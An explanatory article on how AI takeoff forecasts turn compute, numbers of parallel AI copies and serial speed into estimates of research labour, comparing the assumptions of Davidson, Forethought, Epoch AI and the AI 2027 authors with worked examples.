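# Compute, speed and parallel copies in AI takeoff forecasts: how the assumptions work and how to check them

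## What takeoff forecasts calculate

In AI forecasting, takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Estimates of its length run from a few months to several decades. Most forecasters begin from the same observation: a company that has trained an AI able to do research can run many copies of it at once, and those copies can work on building better AI. (A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own task.)

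Forecasters define the start and end of takeoff differently, so two figures for "takeoff speed" may measure different things. Tom Davidson wrote *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He measures from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. He calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary, but notes that a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and that at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures from human-level AI to superintelligence, so Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins.

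Many recent forecasts concern a narrower possibility, a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms drive accelerating AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. "Software" here covers model designs, training methods, data and the surrounding code that lets a model use tools. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) concentrates on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to manufacture at scale. The fixed stock of chips is a simplification. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that chip supplies would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion more likely.

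### What an AI company does with its chips

Computing power, or compute, has three main uses in an AI company. Training produces a new model. Experiments test research ideas, usually at a much smaller scale than a final training run. Inference runs trained models, so the inference budget limits how many copies can work at once. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, most of the compute goes into one large training run. Research teams share the rest, each doing about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. The three uses compete because a chip running a copy that is thinking up experiments cannot run those experiments at the same time.

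Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, which is where the very large numbers in takeoff forecasts come from. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes an example in his Astral Codex Ten review of Davidson's report. A company trains a human-level AI over four months with 10^32 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). It then gives a tenth of that computing power to copies that each need 10^16 FLOP per second, which is enough to run about 100 million of them. Davidson supposes that doubling the quality of AI software would by then take 4 million researcher-years. Dividing this by the number of copies gives about two weeks for the first doubling, which he rounds to a month.

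That short version counts 100 million copies as 100 million researchers and assumes that none of them ever has to wait for a chip to test an idea. Davidson's full model has terms for both problems.

### The calculation in five steps

With those terms in place, the calculation runs as follows.

1. Copies and speed. The forecaster divides the inference budget by the compute that one copy uses, which gives the number of copies. Each copy also has a serial speed: how fast it works through a chain of steps that have to come in order, relative to a human.
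2. Research labour. This is the thinking, coding and planning that goes into AI research, whether people or copies do it. Extra workers add less than proportionally, since they duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results. An exponent between 0 and 1, the parallel penalty λ, expresses the loss.
3. Experiment compute. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. If σ is below 1, scarce compute limits progress however much labour the company has.
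4. Algorithmic progress. Labour and experiments together reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Forecasters often multiply the gain by the physical compute and call the product effective compute. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with the software of 2020.
5. Feedback. Better algorithms let the same chips run more copies or train more capable ones, and the calculation returns to its first step with new numbers.

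For example, an invented laboratory has 100 human researchers who, without AI help, double the efficiency of its software once a year. Its chips can run 1,600 copies of an AI system, each as able as an average researcher there and nine times as fast. There are 16 times as many copies as people, but with λ at 0.5 they count as only four times as many workers (16^0.5 = 4). Multiplying by the speed of nine gives 36 times the research labour of the human staff, compared with 144 times if λ were 1.

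Meanwhile the laboratory has no more experiment compute than before. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is exactly 1, research in the standard formula speeds up by the square root of 36, or six. The first doubling of software efficiency then takes two months instead of the twelve that the human staff would have needed. Forecasters call this factor of six a progress multiplier, meaning how many times faster AI progress runs with AI help than with human researchers alone. The whole difference between 6 and 144 comes from two assumptions about λ and σ.

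The next step repeats the calculation with the improved software. Because the software is twice as efficient, the same chips can run 3,200 copies, and the multiplier rises to about 7.1. If the second doubling requires over 19% more research than the first, it takes longer, and progress slows despite the doubled workforce. If the better algorithms also halve the compute that each experiment needs, the multiplier rises to about 10, and the second doubling can require up to 68% more research and still take less time than the first.

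Forecasters usually summarize this race with one number, r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When research is automated and compute is fixed, progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

### How the idea developed

The feedback step is the oldest part. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966, often dated 1965) reasoned that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as an open question about quantities and compared it to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor. If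 each improvement in an AI leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, the process grows steadily, and if it leads to far more than one, the process explodes.

In 2014, Bostrom distinguished three ways an intellect can exceed a human one. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster at the rest. In the guide's example of how the first two differ, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by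 side find it only a little sooner than one. In a takeoff forecast, serial speed corresponds to Bostrom's speed form and the number of copies to his collective form. Quality enters mainly through research taste, the skill of choosing questions and experiments worth pursuing.

Davidson's 2023 report turned the argument into an economic model that tracks compute and in which AI gradually takes over research, so feedback begins well before full automation. In March 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, isolated the software loop and asked whether AI software has been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, added a dated story with named milestones. Its supplement on takeoff is *Takeoff Forecast*. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the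 forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but served mainly to set out the team's reasoning.

The same group, AI Futures Project, then rebuilt its method in *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), which separates the automation of coding from the automation of research taste and lets the company's compute supply grow during takeoff. The model treats research taste as the main driver of any intelligence explosion, because further gains in coding matter less and less once experiment compute is the constraint.

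### The milestones of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into the gaps between four milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding tasks in AI research at the level of the company's best coder. With 5% of its compute, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, and each agent finishes tasks 30 times as fast as that coder. |
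| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, with the same 30-fold speed and 30-fold numbers. |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is vastly better than the best human researchers. Its lead over a superhuman AI researcher is twice the lead of a superhuman AI researcher over an automated version of the company's median researcher. Speed and numbers are as above. |
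| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the margin that separates that professional from the median one. |

"Twice the lead" is measured on a logarithmic scale. So if the best researcher's labour is worth four times the median researcher's, a superintelligent AI researcher's labour is worth 16 times the best researcher's.

Under the first definition, a superhuman coder must code as well as the best engineer in the company, work fast, and need little enough compute that a company with 500 researchers could run 15,000 agents on a twentieth of its total. Speed is measured in finished tasks, so an agent may meet the standard by making fewer mistakes or by generating text faster. Because the definition includes copies and speed, the first step of the calculation is already complete when the takeoff period begins. A reader who accepts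 a date for the superhuman coder also accepts a claim about how much compute it needs to run.

Davidson's starting point also depends on how much compute is available. For AI to "readily automate" a task in his sense, it must be able to do the task, and there must be enough compute to run a replacement for every person who does it. The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's later model is an "automated coder" that can replace a project's entire coding staff. That short definition gives no multiples, but replacing a whole staff still requires enough copies.

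Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder, even with the generous numbers in its definition, would make overall algorithmic progress only about five times faster. They guess that coding would be about 100 times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments, interpret them and decide what to try next.

### What the dispute is about

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has already reported some acceleration. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes its finding that the company's benchmark scores had been rising at nearly twice their earlier rate. Forecasters disagree about whether such gains compound.

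Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff predict years of progress within months. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. It infers from the historical record that feedback probably outweighs diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is about one year from superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence, but their error margins are wide and they warn that the forecast rests substantially on intuition.

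Critics reply that something other than labour, usually compute, will hold progress back. As Alexander restates their view on Astral Codex Ten, the first few thousand AI researchers would do all the work that needs no large training run or new chip factory, and the other millions would sit idle. Forethought accepts that limits on experiments, and training runs that last months, would slow an explosion. But it argues that better algorithms have historically reduced the resources that both need, so the bottlenecks could ease as progress continues. The forecast depends heavily on this argument, which raised the tolerable increase in difficulty from 19% to 68% in the invented laboratory above.

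Data has had less attention. The AI Futures Project assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Lifland, one of the model's builders, suspects that treating data separately would make his forecast dates for automated coding somewhat later, at least if AI-generated training data proves hard to rely on.

The objection about judgement is harder to put into a formula. A developer can check code by running tests, but has no comparably quick way to check whether an experiment was worth doing, so training an AI to choose experiments well may be much harder than training it to program well. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this by giving a 30% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. In that case, they estimate that human researchers without AI help would need roughly 2 to 15 years to solve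 it.

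## Estimating how many copies can run and how fast

To count the copies, a forecaster divides the computing power available for running a model by the computing power that one person's worth of work would take:

copies = usable inference compute / (compute per token × tokens per second needed to match one human)

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

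Usable inference compute is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times their utilisation, the fraction of that peak they reach in practice. Utilisation is low when chips generate text. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research institute Epoch AI, uses a range of 5% to 30%.

For each token, a model performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per parameter it uses. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and many current models use only some of them for any one token. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion parameters per token, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations.

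The number of tokens per second that matches a human is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI tries two methods. The first uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, which is about 8 tokens a second. The second uses the number of tokens a model needs to finish a task. On software tasks that METR uses to test models, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens for each second of the person's time.

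### An illustrative count

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 10% utilisation. That gives 10^19 usable operations a second. Its model needs 2×10^11 operations per token, and 10 tokens a second match one human, so each human equivalent takes 2×10^12 operations a second. The company can therefore run 5 million human equivalents.

If the model is ten times larger and uses ten times as many tokens for the same work, each human equivalent needs 100 times as much compute, and the same chips can run 50,000 human equivalents.

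Both changes are realistic. A rate of 100 tokens a second is well inside the range for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The larger model would use a trillion parameters, and *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), the *AI 2027* supplement on chips, assumes a 10-trillion-parameter model for early 2027. So two forecasters who agree about the chips could have workforce estimates that differ by a factor of 100.

The formula counts workers at human speed. A copy that works 30 times as fast as a person counts as 30 of these workers, so the 50,000 would become about 1,700 fast copies. Copies can also work around the clock, so one human-speed copy does the work of three eight-hour days in 24 hours. Some estimates include this factor of three and others leave it out.

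### Why a company that can train a model can run so many

Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating one. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 100 days. If it used the same chips just as efficiently afterwards, they could generate 30 trillion tokens in the next 100 days. That is about 3.5 million tokens a second, enough for 350,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. If utilisation drops from 40% in training to 10% in generating text, the chips could run only about 87,000 copies.

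The model's size doesn't affect this estimate, because a larger model needs more chips to train in the same time, and those extra chips can then run it. The inputs that matter are how many tokens the company trained on, how quickly it did so, and how many tokens it takes to replace a person.

*Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, quotes an estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4, each producing 10 words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a company could repurpose its training resources to run "millions of instances" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He matched this to the size of the computing clusters he expected by about 2027.

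### Trading speed against number

The same chips can run many slow copies or a few fast ones, and the fast ones produce less text in total. Using a single utilisation figure therefore implicitly sets a balance between the number of copies and their speed.

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If the chip serves only one copy, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Operators therefore use batching, in which the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to the next token of hundreds of copies. Each copy also needs its own KV cache, which stores the text it has already processed. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it again for each new token.

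Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the numbers for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Suppose B requests share the rack, each with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The arithmetic for the whole batch takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds. Reading from memory takes about 869 + 0.5 × B. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets the total time, which gives these results:

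| Requests sharing the rack | Tokens per second for each | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 330 | 667,000 |

Up to about 870 requests, the operator can add copies and slow the others only a little. Beyond that point, the rack's arithmetic speed limits its total output, so each extra copy leaves fewer tokens per second for the others. A rack costs about the same per hour however many requests it serves, so a token costs about 580 times as much when the rack serves a single request as when it is full.

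These are ideal figures. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, with an added delay of 5 milliseconds per token. That delay alone would limit a single stream of text to 200 tokens a second. Operators recover some speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI says the best versions triple the output speed at a given batch size.

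Dean does a similar calculation for a model of 10 trillion parameters on 1,000 specialised chips that he expects a leading company to have in 2027. Together, the chips would match 100,000 Nvidia H100s in arithmetic and 200,000 in memory speed. At one extreme, each chip holds its own instance of the model and serves 440 copies, so 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second. At the other, each instance is spread over ten chips and serves only ten copies, so 1,000 copies run at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy is 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

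More exotic hardware can extend the range. Dean lists a Cerebras chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, with about 5,800 times the memory speed of an H100. But it holds only 44 gigabytes, so his 10-trillion-parameter model would need about 114 of them. He prices each chip at $2 million to $3 million, so the hardware for one copy of the model would cost roughly $230 million to $340 million.

Long inputs also reduce the number of copies that can run. Research agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, have long inputs because those inputs include code, logs and earlier attempts. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second from Kimi K2.6 if each request had 8,000 tokens of input. With 128,000 tokens of input, the figure is 500 million, a fortieth as much.

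Dean assumes an average context length of 20,000 tokens. If each copy carried 262,000 tokens instead, with nothing else changed, a chip that could hold 440 copies would hold about 34. But newer models store their context far more compactly than he assumes. Kimi K2.6 needs about 33 kilobytes per token of context, while Dean's example, a model ten times the size, uses about 1.25 megabytes. This saving could well cancel the loss from longer contexts, so the number of copies depends as much on the model's design as on the number of chips.

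Forecasters who project the number of copies from peak operations per second may therefore get the growth rate wrong too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports, in a November 2026 entry, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains the gap. Epoch AI's new index assumes agents with 262,000 tokens of stored context, and for that workload one Nvidia GB300 matches eight older H200s. The index measures potential output, but in a check with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Epoch AI expects growth to slow because the next generation of Nvidia chips improves on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2.

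### What the forecasts assume

The best-known figures count different things, which explains much of the gap between them. Two of them come from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates progress after AI has fully automated AI research.

| Estimate | Copies | Speed of each | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 230 tokens a second | 6% of the leading company's compute |
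| Dean, late 2027 | 600,000 | 430 tokens a second | 6% of a larger total |
| Forethought, at the start | 30,000 | 30 times human | One company, fixed stock |
| Forethought, after a millionfold gain in effective compute | 30 million | 120 times human | The same stock |
| Epoch AI, about September 2025 | 7 million (400,000 to about 300 million) | Human | All of OpenAI's inference compute |

Of the figures here, only Dean's start from a detailed account of chips and memory, but they already include part of the takeoff they are used to predict. Between early and late 2027, the model in his forecast shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while improving from a superhuman coder to a superintelligence. He attributes this to AI-automated research. For the end of 2027, his summary gives about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, but his quarterly table gives 600,000 at 430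 tokens a second, so the total output differs by a factor of more than two.

It is also unclear how 230 tokens a second compares with human speed. It is nearly 30 times human speed if a person thinks at 8 tokens a second, but between 0.8 and 8 times if the comparison is based on the tokens GPT-5 spends on METR's tasks. The task-based comparison is the relevant one for Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder milestone, because they define the coder's speed by how fast it finishes tasks. A copy that used as many tokens per task as GPT-5 would have to generate 830 to 8,300 tokens a second to finish tasks 30 times as fast as a person. Future models may need fewer tokens for the same task, or split it among several copies. A forecast that starts from the milestone relies on some improvement of this kind.

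We can also use the formula to check whether 5% of compute is enough for the milestone. For a company with 500 researchers, the milestone requires 15,000 agents, or 450,000 human equivalents. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's total stock in 2025 at 1.1 million H100 equivalents, and 5% of that is 55,000. Under the first set of assumptions in the illustrative count above, 55,000 chips run about 2.75 million human equivalents, six times the requirement. With the larger model and tenfold token use, they run 27,500, about a sixteenth of the requirement.

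Forethought's first figure, 30,000 copies, follows from its definition of an AI that can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. At that ratio, 30,000 copies correspond to 1,000 researchers. The increase to 30 million copies comes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking four times as fast as before and significantly more capable. Multiplying copies by speed, the total rises from 900,000 to 3.6 billion human equivalents on the same stock of chips.

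Forethought says a software explosion could lead to this, and treats a gain of that size in one year as possible rather than likely. If matching a human takes only 10 tokens a second, a copy running at 120 times human speed must generate 1,200 tokens a second. That is close to Dean's fast extreme, where 1,000 specialised chips serve only 1,000 copies. By the same memory arithmetic, running 30 million copies at that speed on one company's chips would require a model that is far smaller than Dean's or needs far fewer tokens to do the same work.

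Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million covers only models and chips that existed in 2025 and tasks those models could already do. It starts from OpenAI's output, which Epoch AI put at 19 trillion tokens a day and checked against the chips available and the number of ChatGPT messages. Dividing that output by a person's thinking speed gives 80 million workers, while dividing it by the tokens used on METR's tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million. An older method compares the chips with the human brain, assumed to perform 10^15 operations a second, and gives only about 100,000. The interval around the estimate is wide largely because these methods define a human equivalent differently.

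Epoch AI's later *Economic impact of AI* (report summary, October 2026) directly estimates how many agents could run at once on the memory shipped through 2027. It puts the worldwide total at 33 to 171 million on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If one company had a tenth of the memory and gave 6% of its share to research agents, it would run between 200,000 and 1 million, which is in line with Dean's numbers. His estimate of how many copies a leading company could run therefore looks reasonable, at least at ordinary speeds, but the speeds he assumes are harder to defend.

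### How cheap the copies are

The milestone definitions in *AI 2027* require AI cheap enough for a company to run many copies. Falling prices seem to support this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, averaged over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds a fall of around 5- to 10-fold a year across knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The rate depends heavily on the level of performance, with Epoch AI also giving a range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year across performance milestones.

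These figures all measure how quickly the price of an ability falls once some model has it. Takeoff forecasts start with an ability that has just appeared, in the newest and usually most expensive model. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with costlier models. So the first AI able to do a researcher's job may run in modest numbers, and the very large numbers would come a year or so later if the trend holds. A fall in price also doesn't always mean more copies per chip. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the decline partly to economic forces, and a company that lowers its price by cutting its profit margin can't run more copies on the same chips.

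The price per token is also a poor guide to the price of finished work, because the number of tokens per task can change by more than the price does. If the price per token halves and an agent uses ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs five times as much. Epoch AI estimates that, at $10 per million tokens, GPT-5 costs $1 to $10 for a task that takes a human an hour, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. That is a large saving when the AI succeeds and nobody has to check the result.

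Failed attempts and checking can cancel out the savings from using AI. Suppose an engineer paid $75 an hour could do a task in one hour. An AI attempt costs $10 in tokens and succeeds half the time, and the engineer needs 30 minutes to check each one. Each attempt then costs $47.50, and a success takes two attempts on average, so the finished task costs $95 instead of $75. Checking makes up $75 of the $95, and that part would remain even if tokens were free. Forecasts of full automation assume that AI can reliably check its own work, which would bring the price close to the cost of the tokens.

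Token totals can also mislead in the other direction. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. OpenRouter's seven-day average in August 2026 was 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Over 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text the model had already processed. Cached tokens cost much less than new ones, but they still occupy memory, the resource that limits how many agents a chip can serve.

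The company also has other uses for its chips. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would take all the compute OpenAI spends on inference, which Epoch AI estimates at 44% of the company's total. Most of that inference serves paying customers. Dean expects the leading company to put only 6% of its compute into running research agents, even in late 2027. He assigns 35% to experiments, 22% to generating training data, 20% to training runs, 13% to customers and 4% to monitoring the AI. He keeps the agents' share low because additional agents would not have enough compute for their experiments. If OpenAI had used 6% of its compute for digital workers in 2025, Epoch AI's estimate would fall from 7 million to just under 1 million.

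Customers will probably compete harder for those chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold, though it calls the demand figures highly uncertain. If a shortage follows, the company could rent out its chips at rising prices, so it would give up more revenue for each copy it runs as a research agent, even though the electricity and hardware for each copy would still be cheap.

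### How many agents companies already run

Anthropic's main internal platform already runs about 30,000 agents at a time. Forethought's example begins with the same number of copies, but those copies match top experts and think 30 times as fast as people. Current agents are less capable. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

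Daily spending per person among OpenAI's heaviest internal users rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in summer 2026. The amounts are smaller at other companies. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple allows some of its software engineers up to $300 a day, and calculates that Meta's 85,000 employees averaged around 1 million output tokens a day each.

Dividing daily spending by the cost of running one agent gives a rough number of agents. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, including the cost of the input. An agent writing 50 tokens a second all day would produce 4.3 million tokens and cost about $260. At that rate, $1,000 a day pays for about four agents running continuously, and $7,000 pays for 27. The heaviest users may therefore be running close to the 30 agents per researcher in the definition of a superhuman coder, although their agents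 are far slower and less skilled than the definition requires. They could instead be paying for fewer agents with faster output or longer inputs.

At the same price, 30,000 agents would cost about $7.8 million a day. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or about $109 million a day. The agents would account for about 7% of that. The real share is probably lower, because customer prices include a profit and agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish. Dean had guessed 4% for 2026 and 6% for 2027.

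## Converting copies and speed into research labour

A company that can run 1,000 AI copies for each of its human researchers will not get 1,000 times as much research done, even if every copy is as able as the person it replaces. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that a country that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least make twice as much of everything. But if two research teams write the same paper, the second version is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do.

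### Why extra workers add less than their number

Duplication is the easiest loss to calculate. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers will test about 10 different ideas, 100 will test about 63, and 1,000 will test all 100. Going from 100 to 1,000 researchers yields only 1.6 times as many tested ideas. If a manager assigned the ideas, 100 researchers could test all 100, but the other 900 would have nothing to test until someone thought of new ideas.

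Some steps also have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, engineers are trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, productivity won't double in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. Better tools can help, such as an accurate simulator of the production line that lets the engineers run many tests at once. Trammell sees the same problem in AI research. More chips allow more experiments to run in parallel, but each experiment contains computations that depend on earlier ones, and only faster chips or other technical advances shorten that sequence.

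Coordination takes time too, because researchers have to divide up a problem, follow each other's results and fit the pieces together. A team of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 contains 4,950. Organisations avoid most of those conversations by splitting into groups with managers, but information then passes through more people and some of it gets lost.

Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If three reviewers each independently miss 30% of the errors in a piece of code, together they miss only 2.7%, whereas three copies with exactly the same blind spots still miss 30%. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He considers the lack of variety among today's AI copies a severe limitation, but expects developers to reduce it eventually because they can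 alter a neural network far more easily than a brain.

In other ways, AI copies should be easier to organise than people. A new copy starts with everything its predecessors learned in training, so it doesn't need years of education, and it can read the team's code and experiment logs at once. It also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in the number of workers a project can use.

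### The parallel penalty

Most forecasts represent all of this with a single parameter, the parallel penalty λ, so that N times as many workers count as N^λ times the labour. The name is slightly confusing, because a higher λ means a smaller loss. At λ = 1 labour grows in proportion to the number of workers, and at λ = 0 extra workers add nothing.

Davidson's takeoff model uses an exponent of 0.7, Forethought uses 0.6, and the AI Futures Project uses 0.5. The lowest value cited is about 0.4, which supposedly comes from studies of software engineering. A thousandfold increase in staff counts as 126 times the labour at 0.7, but only 16 times at 0.4.

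Forecasters have mostly borrowed these exponents from the economics of innovation, where they are common, and none of the values comes from a measurement of AI research. Forethought says it knows of no good evidence about the right value, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied how well research can run in parallel.

λ is hard to estimate from history because fields that hire more researchers also use up their easy discoveries, so a fall in progress per researcher could reflect crowding, growing difficulty or both. Extrapolating λ is also a problem because a takeoff forecast may apply a thousandfold increase in the workforce, or about ten doublings, within a year or two. An exponent that fit two doublings of a human workforce could easily be wrong for the next eight.

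How much λ matters depends on the rest of the forecast. In a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's model, Kannegieter found that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years with the model's best-guess settings, more with conservative settings and less with aggressive ones. Five years is a modest delay for such a drastic change, since at 0.1 a thousandfold increase in workers only doubles the effective labour. The delay is probably modest because Davidson's model also lets physical compute grow, so progress towards automation continues even when extra workers add little. A forecast that holds the stock of chips fixed leaves out this growth.

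Trammell objects to the formula itself because N^λ rises without limit, which implies that a company with enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. He proposes a model with a ceiling instead. Its effective research input is either the raw amount of labour and other inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to use them together, whichever is scarcer. This technology includes tools for coordinating teams of agents.

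Suppose today's tools impose a ceiling, so that a laboratory can use at most 100 times its human staff. At λ = 0.5, a workforce 1,000 times as large as that staff would count as 10 times the labour instead of 32, and further copies would add nothing until the tools improved. If the tools improve as fast as the workforce grows, the standard forecasts still hold. If they improve somewhat more slowly, Trammell still finds an explosion, but a slower one. If they improve much more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely.

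He also believes that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. If so, past data would contain little sign of a ceiling even if one existed. This weakens any estimate of λ based only on history, but it isn't evidence of how high the ceiling is.

### Why speed gets full weight

Serial speed avoids most of these losses. A team that works at 30 times normal speed for one year can do what it would otherwise have done in 30 years, with the same plans and the same number of colleagues to keep informed. Each worker can still learn from one result before choosing the next step. Forecasters therefore usually multiply by speed in full and apply the penalty only to numbers:

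research labour = speed × N^λ

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, defend the value of fast workers by imagining an AI company with fewer researchers and much less time, but the same total compute. Most people would expect this company to make much less algorithmic progress. If so, they should also expect a company with many more researchers, all working much faster, to make much more. The automated company in the thought experiment has 50 times as many workers, who are also 50 times as fast and more capable. Even if λ is only 0.4, the extra workers count as about five times the labour, and their speed multiplies that by another 50.

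The argument is persuasive about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. If current companies already have nearly as much labour as their experiments and tools can use, slowing researchers down could do great damage while speeding them up would bring little benefit. Trammell's ceiling would produce this pattern when the number of researchers changes, and a fixed amount of waiting would produce it when their speed changes.

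Scott Alexander, who helped to write *AI 2027*, responds in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* to sceptics who think that a shortage of compute makes extra researchers useless. He argues that even if adding researchers doesn't help, giving the same researchers higher serial speed "has to count for something". This more modest claim is a good reason to give speed some weight, but the usual formula gives it full weight, which is a much stronger assumption.

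The choice makes a large difference, as the table below shows for a workforce 1,000 times as large as the human staff, with each worker 30 times as fast.

| λ | Labour if only numbers are penalised | Labour if speed is penalised too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.7 | 3,800 | 1,360 |
| 0.6 | 1,900 | 490 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 170 |
| 0.4 | 475 | 60 |

At λ = 0.5, the same workforce counts as 30,000 times, about 950 times or about 170 times the human staff, depending only on how the forecaster applies the penalty.

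A count in human equivalents already includes speed, so raising it to the power λ penalises speed as if it were extra copies. To avoid this easy mistake, forecasters have to keep the number of copies and their speed separate until they have applied the penalty.

Forethought's paper applies λ differently in two calculations. To estimate the first effect of full automation, it assumes 30 copies for each human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, and applies λ only to the number of copies. With λ at 0.6, this gives about 230 times the labour, compared with 59 if λ applied to speed too. In the equation for the later feedback, λ applies to the whole research input. The two calculations can still agree, because the paper measures software improvements by the number of extra copies that would be equally useful. On that measure, a copy that thinks 30 times as fast must count as about 290 copies,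 since 290^0.6 is about 30. Entering it as 30 copies would penalise its speed.

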